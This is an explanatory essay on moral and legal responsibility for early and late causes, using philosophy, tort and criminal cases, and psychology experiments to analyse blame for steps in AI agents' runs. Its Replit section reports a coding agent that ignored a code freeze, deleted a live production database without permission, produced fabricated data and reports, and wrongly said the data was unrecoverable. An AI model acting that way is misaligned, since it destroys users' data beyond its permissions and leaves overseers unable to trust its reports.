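- **Ruben** comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. She breaks her leg. Vargas says Ruben couldn't have foreseen how the beer, his excitement and her wriggling would combine. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility back only as far as the throw, because anyone who throws a child in the air should know that he might drop her.
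- **Paulina** freezes in terror when an alligator approaches her two-year-old son in a Florida park. If she really couldn't move, Fischer and Tognazzini say, she isn't responsible and there is nothing to trace. If we do blame her, it is for not finding out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. We would be much less inclined to blame her if the alligator had turned up in Manhattan.
- **Britney** instantly accepts a dancer's marriage proposal because an earlier, disastrous wedding left her strongly disposed to do so. Either she could have refused, in which case we don't need tracing, or she couldn't, in which case she isn't responsible.

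These replies to the three stories are convincing, but the reply about Jeff raises the question of how vague a description of the foreseen outcome can be. Nearly everyone can foresee that they will offend somebody someday. Fischer and Tognazzini accept that we may be responsible for this, but say we may not be blameworthy, and they don't try to settle how much foresight blame requires. Michael Zimmerman, at the other extreme, requires people to have believed that exactly the kind of event that occurred could result.

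A sensible middle position is that an earlier choice makes someone responsible for a later result only if the risk, as they could have described it at the time, was a good reason to choose differently. "I will treat people badly" is a good reason not to become a jerk. "Something may go wrong" is true of almost every command an AI agent runs, so it can't be enough to make the agent responsible for whatever follows.

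### Choices that add up

Shabo replies to Fischer and Tognazzini with a character called Greg the Greedy, who, unlike Jeff, never decided to become the way he is. Greg has to recommend job cuts at a company with 1,200 employees. He cuts far more jobs than he needs to, hoping for a slightly larger bonus, because he can no longer see the interests of people he considers beneath him as reasons for anything. This inability began in seventh grade, when he started copying the manners of his popular and unpleasant classmates, and it grew gradually through school and college.

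Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life, from his first sneer to his first job, and argues that there was no point at which Greg should have foreseen that he would one day cause serious hardship out of indifference. But Greg knew at each stage that he was being unkind, and he kept ignoring reasons to change. Shabo thinks blame can pass from stage to stage and build up, even though we can't trace it to any single moment.

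To support this, he imagines a second man with nearly the same history who can still just about recognise other people's interests. That man seems at fault for becoming so callous, and it would be odd to excuse Greg because he became worse. One could object that the second man is directly to blame for his own report, which may affect how we judge his past. Still, anyone who excuses Greg has to explain at what point blame stopped accumulating.

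As a compromise, Shabo suggests requiring foresight when the outcome depends on what someone did at one pivotal time, as with Max's drinking, but not when a person's character forms gradually. He says he doesn't know whether this will work.

Something similar can happen within one run of an AI agent. Most of the coding failures that Shen and colleagues measured were gradual. An agent that ignores ten minor warnings may never reach a step where it could have foreseen the final failure. We can fault it for ignoring each warning without deciding whether those faults together make it responsible for the final failure.

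### Blame for not knowing

Unlike Max, who lost control of his actions, some people stay in control but don't realize what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a fitness center and presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm.

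John's ignorance seems to excuse him, unless it was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. In 1983, Holly Smith called this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong. In the earlier server example, the agent's failure to check its manual at step 2 was a benighting act, because it left the agent unaware at step 8 that the instructions were out of date. Most philosophers think that ignorance doesn't fully excuse people who are to blame for it.

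Zimmerman in 1997 and Gideon Rosen in 2004 turned this idea into an argument that we are rarely to blame for what we do in ignorance. It runs as follows:

1. John is to blame for starting the treadmill unknowingly only if he is to blame for not knowing what the button did.
2. We can't choose our beliefs at will, so he is to blame for not knowing only if it resulted from an earlier act for which he is to blame, such as throwing away the booklet.
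3. He is to blame for that act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, he must be to blame for *that* ignorance, and we have to look for a still earlier act.

This regress stops only at an act that someone performed while consciously believing that, all things considered, they shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia. People rarely throw away booklets in that frame of mind, and Rosen adds that we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted that way. Rosen and Zimmerman also apply the argument to moral ignorance. If John knew what the button did but had grown up in a society that taught him he was entitled to hurt women, he would also be blameless unless he had knowingly done something wrong to preserve that belief.

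Most philosophers think that something must have gone wrong in this argument, but they disagree about what.

One response is that John doesn't have to be *consciously* thinking that his act is wrong. Someone who goes to the park for a break may also be going because it's pleasant and his friends are often there, even if he isn't thinking about these things when he decides. A background belief that an act is wrong could influence a decision in the same way. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. Other defenders of this approach say being aware of a *risk* of doing wrong can be enough. This would make many more people blameworthy, but not someone who never considered the possibility.

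William FitzPatrick argues that people can be to blame for their ignorance if it comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, even if they don't see these as vices. His example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. Neil Levy objects that Potter, as he sees things, has no reason to question his methods, so we can't reasonably expect him to. This objection is hard to accept in full, because it implies that the more complacent people are, the less we can blame them.

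Other philosophers think blame depends on how much regard an action shows for other people. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him, whatever the slaveholder believes about slavery. This is a strong reply in cases of moral ignorance. But most of these philosophers still require people to know the facts about what they are doing, so their view doesn't explain why we might blame John for the accident with the light switch.

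Capacitarians depart furthest from Rosen and Zimmerman, holding that people can be directly to blame for what they do unknowingly if they should and could have known better. George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school keeps her for several hours instead of the usual few minutes, and she forgets the dog, which she finds unconscious. She bears the dog no ill will, and it's hard to find an earlier fault, since leaving it for a few minutes wasn't wrong. Many people would still blame her for forgetting.

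Fischer and Tognazzini would probably disagree. In Angela Smith's example of forgetting a close friend's birthday, they trace the fault to earlier omissions, such as not putting the date in a calendar. They say she wouldn't be responsible if she had taken every reasonable precaution and still forgot. Capacitarians have to explain how Alessandra could be responsible, given that we don't directly control whether we remember something. George Sher accepts this and gives up the control requirement, while others argue that we do have the relevant kind of control over what we notice and remember.

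The capacitarian standard resembles judging each step of an agent's run by the evidence the agent had and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. It doesn't require a conscious decision to do wrong, so the regress never starts. Rosen could reply that falling short of a standard isn't the same as deserving blame. That matters if we want to punish or resent someone, but an engineer deciding which step to correct only needs to know that the step fell short.

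### Explaining blame without tracing

Some philosophers think we can blame drunk drivers without tracing. As Agule reports, Matt King argues that getting drunk to the point of incapacity usually creates an unjustified risk. Someone who creates such a risk is reckless if they are aware of it, and negligent if they aren't but should be. We already hold people responsible for reckless and negligent acts and for their foreseeable consequences. Max is therefore responsible for drinking recklessly and for the child's resulting death, much as someone who drops a brick from a roof is responsible for the harm it causes. We don't also have to hold him responsible for how he drove.

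Khoury (2012), in *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences*, goes further and, according to Shabo, denies that we are blameworthy for consequences at all. On this view, consequences matter only as evidence of the attitude with which someone acted. The child's death may help show how little Max cared about other people's safety, but it doesn't make him any more blameworthy than if the road had been empty.

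Agule argues that tracing is both unnecessary and mistaken. Suppose a patient takes the only drug that will save her life, knowing that it occasionally causes delirium. She arranges for a nurse to watch her, but becomes delirious and injures the nurse. Fischer and Ravizza's principle seems to make her responsible for the attack, because she chose freely to take the drug and could foresee the risk. But she did nothing wrong in taking it, and it would be unfair to blame her for what it made her do.

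A defender of tracing could reply that the patient is responsible but not blameworthy, or could limit tracing to earlier choices that were wrong. The second reply gives the right verdict on both the patient and Max, but it relies so heavily on the wrongness of the earlier choice that one may wonder what tracing adds. Agule thinks defenders of tracing face a dilemma because they have to show both that it changes our verdicts and that we should want the change.

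The strongest case for tracing involves a serious wrong committed while drunk. Agule describes Elie Arsenault, who in 1954 shot and killed Harriet Hinckley after they had shared 11 pints of liquor, along with barbiturates, over several days. He remembered little of it. If he was completely incapacitated, without tracing we can blame him for getting into that state and perhaps for her death as a foreseeable result, but not for the decision to shoot her. Many people will think this leaves something out.

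Shabo makes a related objection to Khoury, whose definition of a consequence excludes events described in terms of the agent's state of mind. Khoury's view therefore doesn't cover a drunk person's decision to drive, and Shabo thinks we need to explain blame for such decisions too. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, finds it hard to see how a theory without tracing could explain why a drunk driver is responsible for running someone over. King does seem to explain this, since running someone over is a consequence of drinking recklessly, but he can't treat the drunken act as a further wrong for which the driver is to blame.

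### The same choice with different luck

Suppose Ann and Ben drink the same amount at the same party, become completely incapacitated, and drive home along the same road. Ben's car hits and kills a child who steps out in front of it, while Ann gets home without anyone stepping out in front of hers.

| View | Ann, who gets home safely | Ben, who kills a child |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible for drinking and for driving drunk | Responsible for these and for the death |
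| King | Responsible for drinking recklessly | Responsible for this and for the death as its consequence |
| Khoury | Blameworthy for drinking | Exactly as blameworthy as Ann |
| Rosen and Zimmerman | Blameless, unless she consciously did wrong | Blameless, unless he consciously did wrong |

If Ben is more blameworthy than Ann, it is because of something neither controlled. Philosophers call this resultant luck, the kind of moral luck that concerns how an action turns out. It is awkward for a theory based on the claim that people are responsible only for what they can control. Khoury avoids the problem by giving Ann and Ben equal blame. But Ben, unlike Ann, has killed a child, and it would be strange if he felt no more need than she did to apologise to the parents.

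We can keep both thoughts by separating how much blame people deserve from what they are to blame for. Ben is to blame for a death and Ann isn't, but they deserve the same amount of blame because they showed the same disregard for other people's safety. This means giving up the idea that killing someone always makes a reckless person worse than an equally reckless person who is lucky, which seems acceptable because Ann's choice was no better than Ben's.

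For AI agents, the distinction affects which runs engineers should examine. Suppose 100 copies of the agent in the server example skip the check on their manuals. About five of them break a server, but the skipped check is equally faulty in every run. If the company has to explain the broken servers, it should trace the damage to the skipped check in those five runs. But an engineer who studies only failed runs will miss about 95 of the 100 skipped checks.

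## Proximate cause and intervening acts in law

Ben, the drunk driver who killed a child, may deserve no more blame than Ann, who got home safely, but only Ben caused a death for which a court could make him pay damages. Courts usually decide such claims by asking first whether the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the harm, and then whether the two are connected closely enough for the defendant to be liable. Lawyers traditionally call the second requirement "proximate cause", although the conduct that leads to liability often isn't the cause nearest to the harm. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law on civil wrongs, therefore uses the term "scope of liability" instead (H2O Open Casebook).

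### Factual cause and scope of liability

Courts mostly use the but-for test to establish factual cause, and nearly everything passes it. According to Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, the Restatement narrows this down by ordinarily holding careless people liable for physical harm only if their carelessness was a factual cause of it and the harm falls within the scope of liability.

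One test of the scope of liability is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. As in the case of Jeff the Jerk, the answer depends on how generally we describe what happened.

Section 29 of the Restatement gives a more definite test, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a company lets its agent delete data without asking for confirmation. This is careless because data could be lost, so the company is liable if the agent wipes a customer's records. But suppose the deletion frees some disk space, an unrelated program uses the space to install a faulty update, and the update shuts down the customer's payroll. The missing confirmation is a but-for cause of the shutdown, but the company isn't liable for the shutdown because that risk isn't what made the missing confirmation careless. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014),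 the US Supreme Court likewise said that proximate cause excludes results so weakly linked to the conduct that they are "mere fortuity" (reproduced in H2O Open Casebook's *Scope of the Risk*).

Zipursky (2009) points out that foreseeability bears on whether the defendant was careless, whether the defendant owed anyone a duty, and whether the carelessness was a proximate cause. He is sympathetic to the Restatement's general aim but thinks it would work better if we understood negligence as a wrong done to particular people. On that view, someone who is careless towards one person isn't automatically liable to another.

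### When somebody else acts later

Suppose an engineer, Maya, turns off her company's backups on Monday and carelessly forgets to turn them back on. On Friday her colleague Tom deletes the customer database. Each is a but-for cause of the permanent loss.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a later act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. If Tom thought he was deleting a test database, his act wasn't informed, and Maya is still a cause of the loss. If he wanted revenge and knew that there were no backups, his act breaks the chain, and the loss traces back only to him. The rule fits the way we usually talk about deliberate wrongs, as when we say that the arsonist, rather than the shop that sold him the matches, burned down the house.

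Conduct is sometimes careless because of what other people may do. In an example from *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009), Owen gives his car keys to Duncan, who is obviously drunk, and Duncan runs down Petra. No sensible court would excuse Owen just because Duncan was driving. Section 34 of the Restatement therefore applies the same test with or without an intervening act, which is whether the harm came from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful. Companies keep backups partly to protect themselves against sabotage, so Maya could remain liable even if Tom acted out of revenge.

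Courts have accepted that even a crime may not break the chain of causation. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarises a lower court as stating that an intentional or criminal act doesn't break the chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the risks that the defendant should have foreseen. Goldberg and Zipursky worry about this approach because, they argue, several sections of the Restatement together create a general liability for negligently enabling other people's wrongs. They propose a framework that they think fits existing decisions better.

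Hart and Honoré's rule tends to protect an early actor if someone else later acted deliberately. The Restatement's test protects the early actor only if the later events were not part of the danger that actor created. When the later act is a mistake, which is far more common than sabotage in the runs of AI agents, an earlier careless person will usually remain liable under both approaches.

### When both acts are the same person's

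When one person acts carelessly twice, it rarely matters in a civil claim which act caused the harm, since the same defendant pays either way. It matters more in criminal law, where a murder conviction normally requires that the killer had the necessary intention during the act that caused the death.

That requirement causes trouble when the intention and the fatal act come at different times. In the Privy Council's *Meli v The Queen* (1954), usually called *Thabo Meli*, four men planned to kill another man. They struck him over the head in a hut, thought he was dead, and rolled him over a low cliff to make the death look like an accident. He died of exposure at the foot of the cliff. The men argued that the blows they struck intending to kill him weren't fatal, and that they had no such intention when they left him at the cliff because they thought he was already dead. The court refused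 to divide "what was really one transaction" and upheld the murder convictions.

*Church* (1966) involved no plan. Cyril Church knocked Sylvia Nott unconscious in a fight. According to *R v Church [1965] 2 WLR 1220*, he spent half an hour trying to wake her, decided that she was dead and threw her into a river, where she drowned. The trial judge assessed the last act by what Church believed at the time. Futility Closet's *Malice Aforethought* (2012) reports that the judge told the jury that "you cannot cause death or serious bodily harm to a corpse". The jury found Church guilty of manslaughter, not murder. The appeal court found errors in the judge's directions but upheld the conviction. It also said that the jury could have found him guilty of murder if they thought his conduct, from the first blow to the river, was a series of acts designed to kill or seriously injure her.

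The court in *Le Brun*, decided in 1991 and reported in 1992, explained the connection differently. A man knocked his wife unconscious in an argument, then dropped her while moving her. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Le Brun [1992] QB 61*, the fall fractured her skull and killed her. Lord Lane said that an interval between the blow and the fatal act doesn't excuse the defendant if both belong to the same sequence of events. In a passage quoted in *Regina v Le Brun*, he added that this was "certainly so" where the defendant's later acts were meant to conceal the assault. He also thought one could treat the case as a matter of causation, because the blow started a chain of events that moving her didn't break. His wording leaves open whether a defendant is responsible for the death if he drops the victim while carrying her to a doctor.

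Similarly, the agent with the outdated manual was at fault at step 2 for not checking the manual, but the damage came at step 8, when following the manual was reasonable. If we judge each step separately, as the trial judge in *Church* did, no single step was both faulty and damaging. We could join steps 2 and 8 because both were part of one attempt to update the server and the unchecked manual led directly to the later command. That wouldn't justify joining two unrelated errors just because the same agent made them.

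In the House of Lords case *Regina v Miller* (1983), by contrast, the fault came after the fire had started. A man squatting in an empty house fell asleep while smoking, and his cigarette set fire to his mattress. When he woke, he moved to another room and left it burning. He hadn't started the fire deliberately or recklessly, but the court upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exclude criminal liability for failing to take measures "within one's power to counteract a danger that one has oneself created".

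Applied to an agent's run, *Miller* suggests that an innocent early error can make a later omission more blameworthy. An agent that reasonably misreads an ambiguous file isn't at fault for the mistake. But if it then sees customer records disappearing and carries on, it has failed to stop a danger it created. It is only expected to do what is in its power, so it wouldn't be at fault for letting the deletion finish if it had no way to stop it.

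### Prior fault and the last clear chance

Sometimes a person is in no condition to be at fault when the harm occurs. Suppose a man wants to attack his neighbour, drinks until he doesn't know what he is doing, and then attacks him. Continental European lawyers discuss such cases under the heading *actio libera in causa* (Latin for "an action free in its cause"), which is the legal counterpart of tracing.

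Punishing a man who attacks someone while drunk has been justified in two ways. The first holds that he commits the offence by getting drunk, using his later self as a tool. But drinking doesn't look much like an assault, and it would be odd to convict him of an attempted one if he fell asleep after the first bottle. The second treats the attack as the offence and makes an exception to the rule that people must be responsible for their actions at the time they act. This seems more natural, but it punishes him for an act he couldn't control at the time. English courts have also looked back to the earlier choice. In the trial of a man who killed someone while on drugs, the judge told the jury to consider whether he must have realised, before taking them, that such acts would be dangerous.

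If a company starts an agent at midnight with permission to delete anything and nobody watching, no employee can stop a bad command at 3 a.m. This doesn't excuse the company, because it could have arranged supervision before midnight. The result is the same under ordinary negligence law, without a special doctrine, because starting the agent this way was itself careless.

The last clear chance rule instead places responsibility late in the sequence. Under the old common law, claimants who had been at all careless could recover nothing. Judges softened this by letting them recover if the defendant had the last opportunity to avoid the harm. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a public road with its front feet tied, and a wagon ran into it. The owner still won because the driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care.

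This rule would put all the responsibility for the agent's error on the last of its five missed chances to catch it. The rule's main weakness is that it lets the first careless party off completely just because someone else later missed a chance to prevent the harm. Most American courts dropped it when they began to divide damages according to fault, as California did in 1975. However, *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) defends a narrower version. If someone has a duty to protect the victim, sees that earlier negligence is about to cause harm, and does nothing about an obvious risk, it may make sense to hold only that person liable, especially if the first wrongdoer was trying their best.

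### When the later act is an AI agent's

These rules assume that a court can hold the later actor liable. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so no court can order it to pay damages. If its actions could break the causal chain, its victims might have nobody to claim from. The useful question is therefore whether a later step by the agent cuts off the liability of the people or companies that developed, deployed or used it.

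In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

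The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence of what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it or who else was at fault. This concern was reasonable for the first version of the bill, which made no exceptions. The final law lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

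Supporters argued that waiting for the courts could take decades, during which companies might develop new ways of blaming their systems. But the Senate analysis found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, so the law may change fewer results than its supporters hope. The exceptions also let a company argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, even though it can't argue that the agent acted by itself. Courts will have to decide how specifically a company needed to foresee the agent's behaviour. If it is enough to foresee that an agent might delete data without permission, each reported incident should make the argument harder to make.

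Another *person's* later act can still break the causal chain. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission to delete a database. If the agent clearly states that the database holds live customer data, and the user approves the deletion anyway, the developer has a good argument that this was a free and informed choice. If the agent instead calls it a test database, the approval isn't informed, and under Hart and Honoré's rule it wouldn't break the chain back to the developer.

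### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring the victim to prove fault. It applies to products that first reach the market or are put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released that day outside both the old rules and the new ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

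Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes this easier through several presumptions, all of which defendants can rebut. The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a claimant has shown that the product was defective, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. The court must also presume a defect or causation if proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that it is likely.

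The directive's introductory recitals (Council of the European Union, 2024) apply this directly to AI. Claimants can show that proof would be excessively difficult without explaining how the AI system works. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A product is also presumed defective if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. For an agent, the required logs could include the record of its run, which is needed to work out which step went wrong.

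Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same if a third party's conduct contributes to the damage along with a defect. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. Such an attack is usually free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's rule would tend to relieve the manufacturer of liability, but the directive doesn't. The victim's own negligence can still reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies can dispute their shares afterwards.

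However, these rules will cover few of the incidents described so far. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. A family that loses its photographs could claim, but a company that loses its customer database would have to rely on national law or its contracts.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build and run software by describing what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts, both on Replit's platform. Most of what we know about the incident comes from his posts and the agent's messages to him.

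The earliest relevant step was Replit's decision to let the agent change the live database. Without that access, the data would have survived, so the decision is a but-for cause of the loss. Data loss is also the main risk of giving an agent such access, so the loss falls within the scope of liability if the decision was careless. Replit separated databases after the incident, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. That suggests a safer design was feasible, but not that Replit should have adopted it earlier.

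Next, Lemkin kept using the agent after it had disobeyed him. In a post from 18 July, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to work "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". His continued use is also a but-for cause of the deletion, and it is Replit's best argument. But he knew only that the agent made changes when he had told it not to, not that it would delete the database. A court might reduce his compensation because he took that risk, but his choice to continue seems too poorly informed to remove Replit's liability completely.

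He then told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) calls this a "code and action freeze", intended to prevent any changes to live systems. The instruction counts in his favour, but it was a weak safeguard because he had seen the agent ignore other instructions. The agent's access mattered because only its obedience kept the freeze in place.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without permission. SFist (2025) reports that it called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such an explanation without access to what led to its earlier command, so the message is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The reason for the deletion makes little legal difference. The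 deletion was the immediate cause of the loss, but it was also the danger that made the agent's access risky, so it doesn't break the chain of causation back to Replit.

SFist also says the agent tried to cover up the deletion with fabricated reports and user data. But Tom's Hardware lists made-up data among the problems Lemkin had run into before that day, so at least some of it can't have been meant to hide the deletion. Fabrications made after the deletion couldn't have caused it, though they could have delayed its discovery.

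The agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable could have done more harm. The Stack reports that Lemkin seemed to believe it, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. If he had therefore given up on the data, Replit might have argued that he should have read the documentation. Air Canada lost with a similar argument, that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. *Miller* is also a useful comparison because someone who has created a danger should take the available steps to limit it, which here meant restoring the database. Since the agent can't owe a legal duty, any such duty would fall on Replit.

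Reports disagree about whether the loss was permanent. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says it was, but the OECD marks at least part of that entry as AI-generated. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data, which fits the documentation. If the data was recovered, the harm was mainly lost time and disruption.

AI Incident Database's *Replit* lists the company as both developer and deployer, so a court wouldn't have to divide liability between two businesses. If the same thing happened in California today, AB 316 would prevent Replit from arguing that the agent had deleted the database autonomously, but not from pointing to Lemkin's decision to continue. The new European rules wouldn't help Lemkin, because they don't cover data used for professional purposes, such as business contacts. The result might depend more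 on his contract with Replit than on any theory of causation, since courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

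## How people judge early and late causes

Even with legal rules, jurors have to decide what caused an outcome, and engineers rely on annotators to mark the step that made a run fail. Jurors and annotators both have to pick one or two causes from many, which psychologists call causal selection. In experiments, people sometimes favour the later event (a recency effect) and sometimes the earlier one (a primacy effect).

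Miller and Gunasegaram (1990) devised a much-repeated experiment on recency. Two people, Jones and Cooper, each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, so neither wins. Byrne, Culhane and Tasso (1995) report in *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* that more than 80% of participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail. They also thought that Cooper would feel guiltier and that Jones would tend to blame him. Yet both results were due to chance, and changing either one would have won the money.

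Miller and Gunasegaram found something similar with school tests. Participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would ask about it. When the questions didn't match their guesses, they criticised the teacher more for writing the test after they had guessed than for writing it before.

Vinokur and Ajzen (1982) had found the opposite preference, with participants giving more weight to an earlier cause than to the immediate one. Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) also found a primacy effect when they asked people to imagine how a chain of events could have turned out differently. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, reconcile the two sets of results by how the events are connected. People tend to imagine changing the first event if each one causes the next, and the last event if they are independent, like the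 two coin tosses.

By that rule, people should imagine changing step 2 of the database example, since the agent's false conclusion led to the deletion. But they might still blame the deletion more. *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly, and they rated later events as more causal, even within a causal chain. The event people imagine changing isn't always the one they rate as most causal.

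### Three explanations

One explanation is that people blame the event they can most easily imagine going differently. Byrne, Culhane and Tasso think the first event in a sequence sets the scene for the rest, so people treat it as fixed and imagine changing what comes later. They tested this with a card game in which two players win if they pick the same colour. Jones picks a black card, but a technical fault stops the game. When it restarts, he picks red, Brady picks black, and they lose. On their account, Jones's first black card now sets the scene, and his red card departs from it. People no longer preferred to change Brady's card, although it was still the most recent, so remembering the last event better can't be the whole explanation.

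However, the action people imagine changing doesn't determine whom they blame. In another card game, two players needed different colours and both picked black. When the rule mentioned only red cards, 40% of 96 students imagined changing the first player's card and 24% the second's. But 62% expected the first player to blame the second more, and 10% expected the reverse.

Another explanation is that people judge how much each event changed the probability of the outcome. *Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) proposes that people evaluate each event given what had already happened. If $E$ is the outcome and $e_1, \dots, e_t$ are the events so far, we can write the contribution of event $t$ as

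$$c_t = \bigl|\Pr(E \mid e_1,\dots,e_t) - \Pr(E \mid e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})\bigr|.$$

Jones and Cooper win if their coin tosses match, so they start with a 50% chance. After Jones tosses a head, the chance is still 50%, and after Cooper tosses a tail, it is zero. Cooper's toss therefore makes the entire contribution to the loss. In a causal chain, the first event often makes all the others likely, so it can make most of the contribution. Spellman found both patterns in four experiments with college students. She concluded that the ease of imagining an alternative didn't explain her results, though it might affect how people estimate the probabilities.

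In the restarted card game, Jones's abandoned card had no effect on the chance of winning, yet it changed which card people wanted to alter. This finding fits poorly with Spellman's account but doesn't contradict it, because the experiment measured what people imagined, while the account is about what they consider a cause.

The remaining explanation is that people look for a deliberate act. Lagnado and Channon varied whether an event in the sequence was intentional. Participants rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than physical events, and gave higher ratings to actions whose results were easier to foresee. Reuter and colleagues (2014) found in *The good, the bad, and the timely* that both the order of events and moral judgement affect which event people select as the cause.

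*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports a finding by Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) that people preferred voluntary actions to physical events as causes even when both changed the probability of the outcome by the same amount. This suggests that people don't prefer deliberate acts only because someone who intends an outcome is good at making it likely. The preference resembles Hart and Honoré's rule about deliberate later acts.

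### A chain on which the explanations disagree

Suppose lightning damages a company's disk on Monday. The company will permanently lose its data if an alarm fails to report the damage and the server restarts before Friday's inspection. Suppose also that lightning damages the disk in 1% of weeks, the alarm misses such damage 80% of the time, and the server restarts before Friday in 90% of weeks. On Tuesday an angry employee turns off the alarm, hoping the company will lose data. On Wednesday a technician restarts the server, and the company loses the data.

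| Event | Chance of loss afterwards | Rise | Why people might select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | 1% | | |
| Lightning damages the disk | 72% | 71 points | Largest change in probability |
| Employee turns off the alarm | 90% | 18 points | Deliberate |
| Technician restarts the server | 100% | 10 points | Most recent |

People who judge by probability should select the lightning, and people who look for a deliberate act should select the employee. It's harder to predict which event people can most easily imagine happening differently. It could be the restart, because it is the most recent, but people also find it easier to imagine changes to unusual actions than to routine ones, and to events under someone's control than to events outside it. Both tendencies favour the employee's action. A theory that appeals to so many factors can fit most results afterwards, so it is difficult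 to test on a case like this.

Hilton and colleagues' result suggests that many people would select the employee. But the two causes they compared changed the probability equally, so we can't infer from it whether people would select a deliberate act that raised the probability by 18 points over a bolt of lightning that raised it by 71.

### Where people depart from value drops

Spellman's measure is close to the value drop, because a rise in the chance of failure is a fall in the chance of success. But her measure uses the beliefs of whoever is judging, while Shen and colleagues estimated an agent's chance of success by restarting it. Spellman found that people's judgments depended on the order in which they learned about the events as well as the order in which the events happened, whereas a measured value drop doesn't depend on the order in which we read the log.

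People also blame agents for what they do after the outcome is certain. Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked 41 people to judge 32 teams of three athletes, who performed one after another and each scored from 0 to 10. A team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics. If the first two athletes scored 4 points or fewer between them, the team had already failed, and the third athlete's value drop would be zero whatever she did.

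When all three athletes on a team had the same low score and the team had already failed before the third athlete's turn, participants gave her about 2 points less blame than her teammates, on a scale of 10. If she could still have saved the team, they blamed all three about equally. So the certainty of failure reduced her blame, as Spellman's account predicts, but didn't remove it. Participants also blamed her more for a bad performance than for a good one, even when neither could have changed the result.

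Gerstenberg and Lagnado think people also consider whether an athlete's performance would have mattered if her teammates had done better. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility works similarly. Gerstenberg and Lagnado acknowledge that participants may instead have mainly rated each athlete's score and then adjusted for the situation.

The researchers then told 78 other people that the athletes didn't know one another's scores. In the teams with equal scores, the third athlete no longer got less blame when the team had already failed. Her effect on the team's chances was the same as before, so a measure based only on probability can't explain the difference. People seem to excuse someone for not making a pointless effort only if she knew it was pointless.

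In cases of preemption, people's judgments differ even more sharply from attributions based on value drops. Gerstenberg and Lagnado describe an experiment by Mandel (2003) in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash before the poison can work. People select the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death certain. They would presumably also say that the manual wipe at 23:00 destroyed the customer records, even if the job scheduled for midnight had made the loss inevitable.

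### One explanation for both recency and primacy

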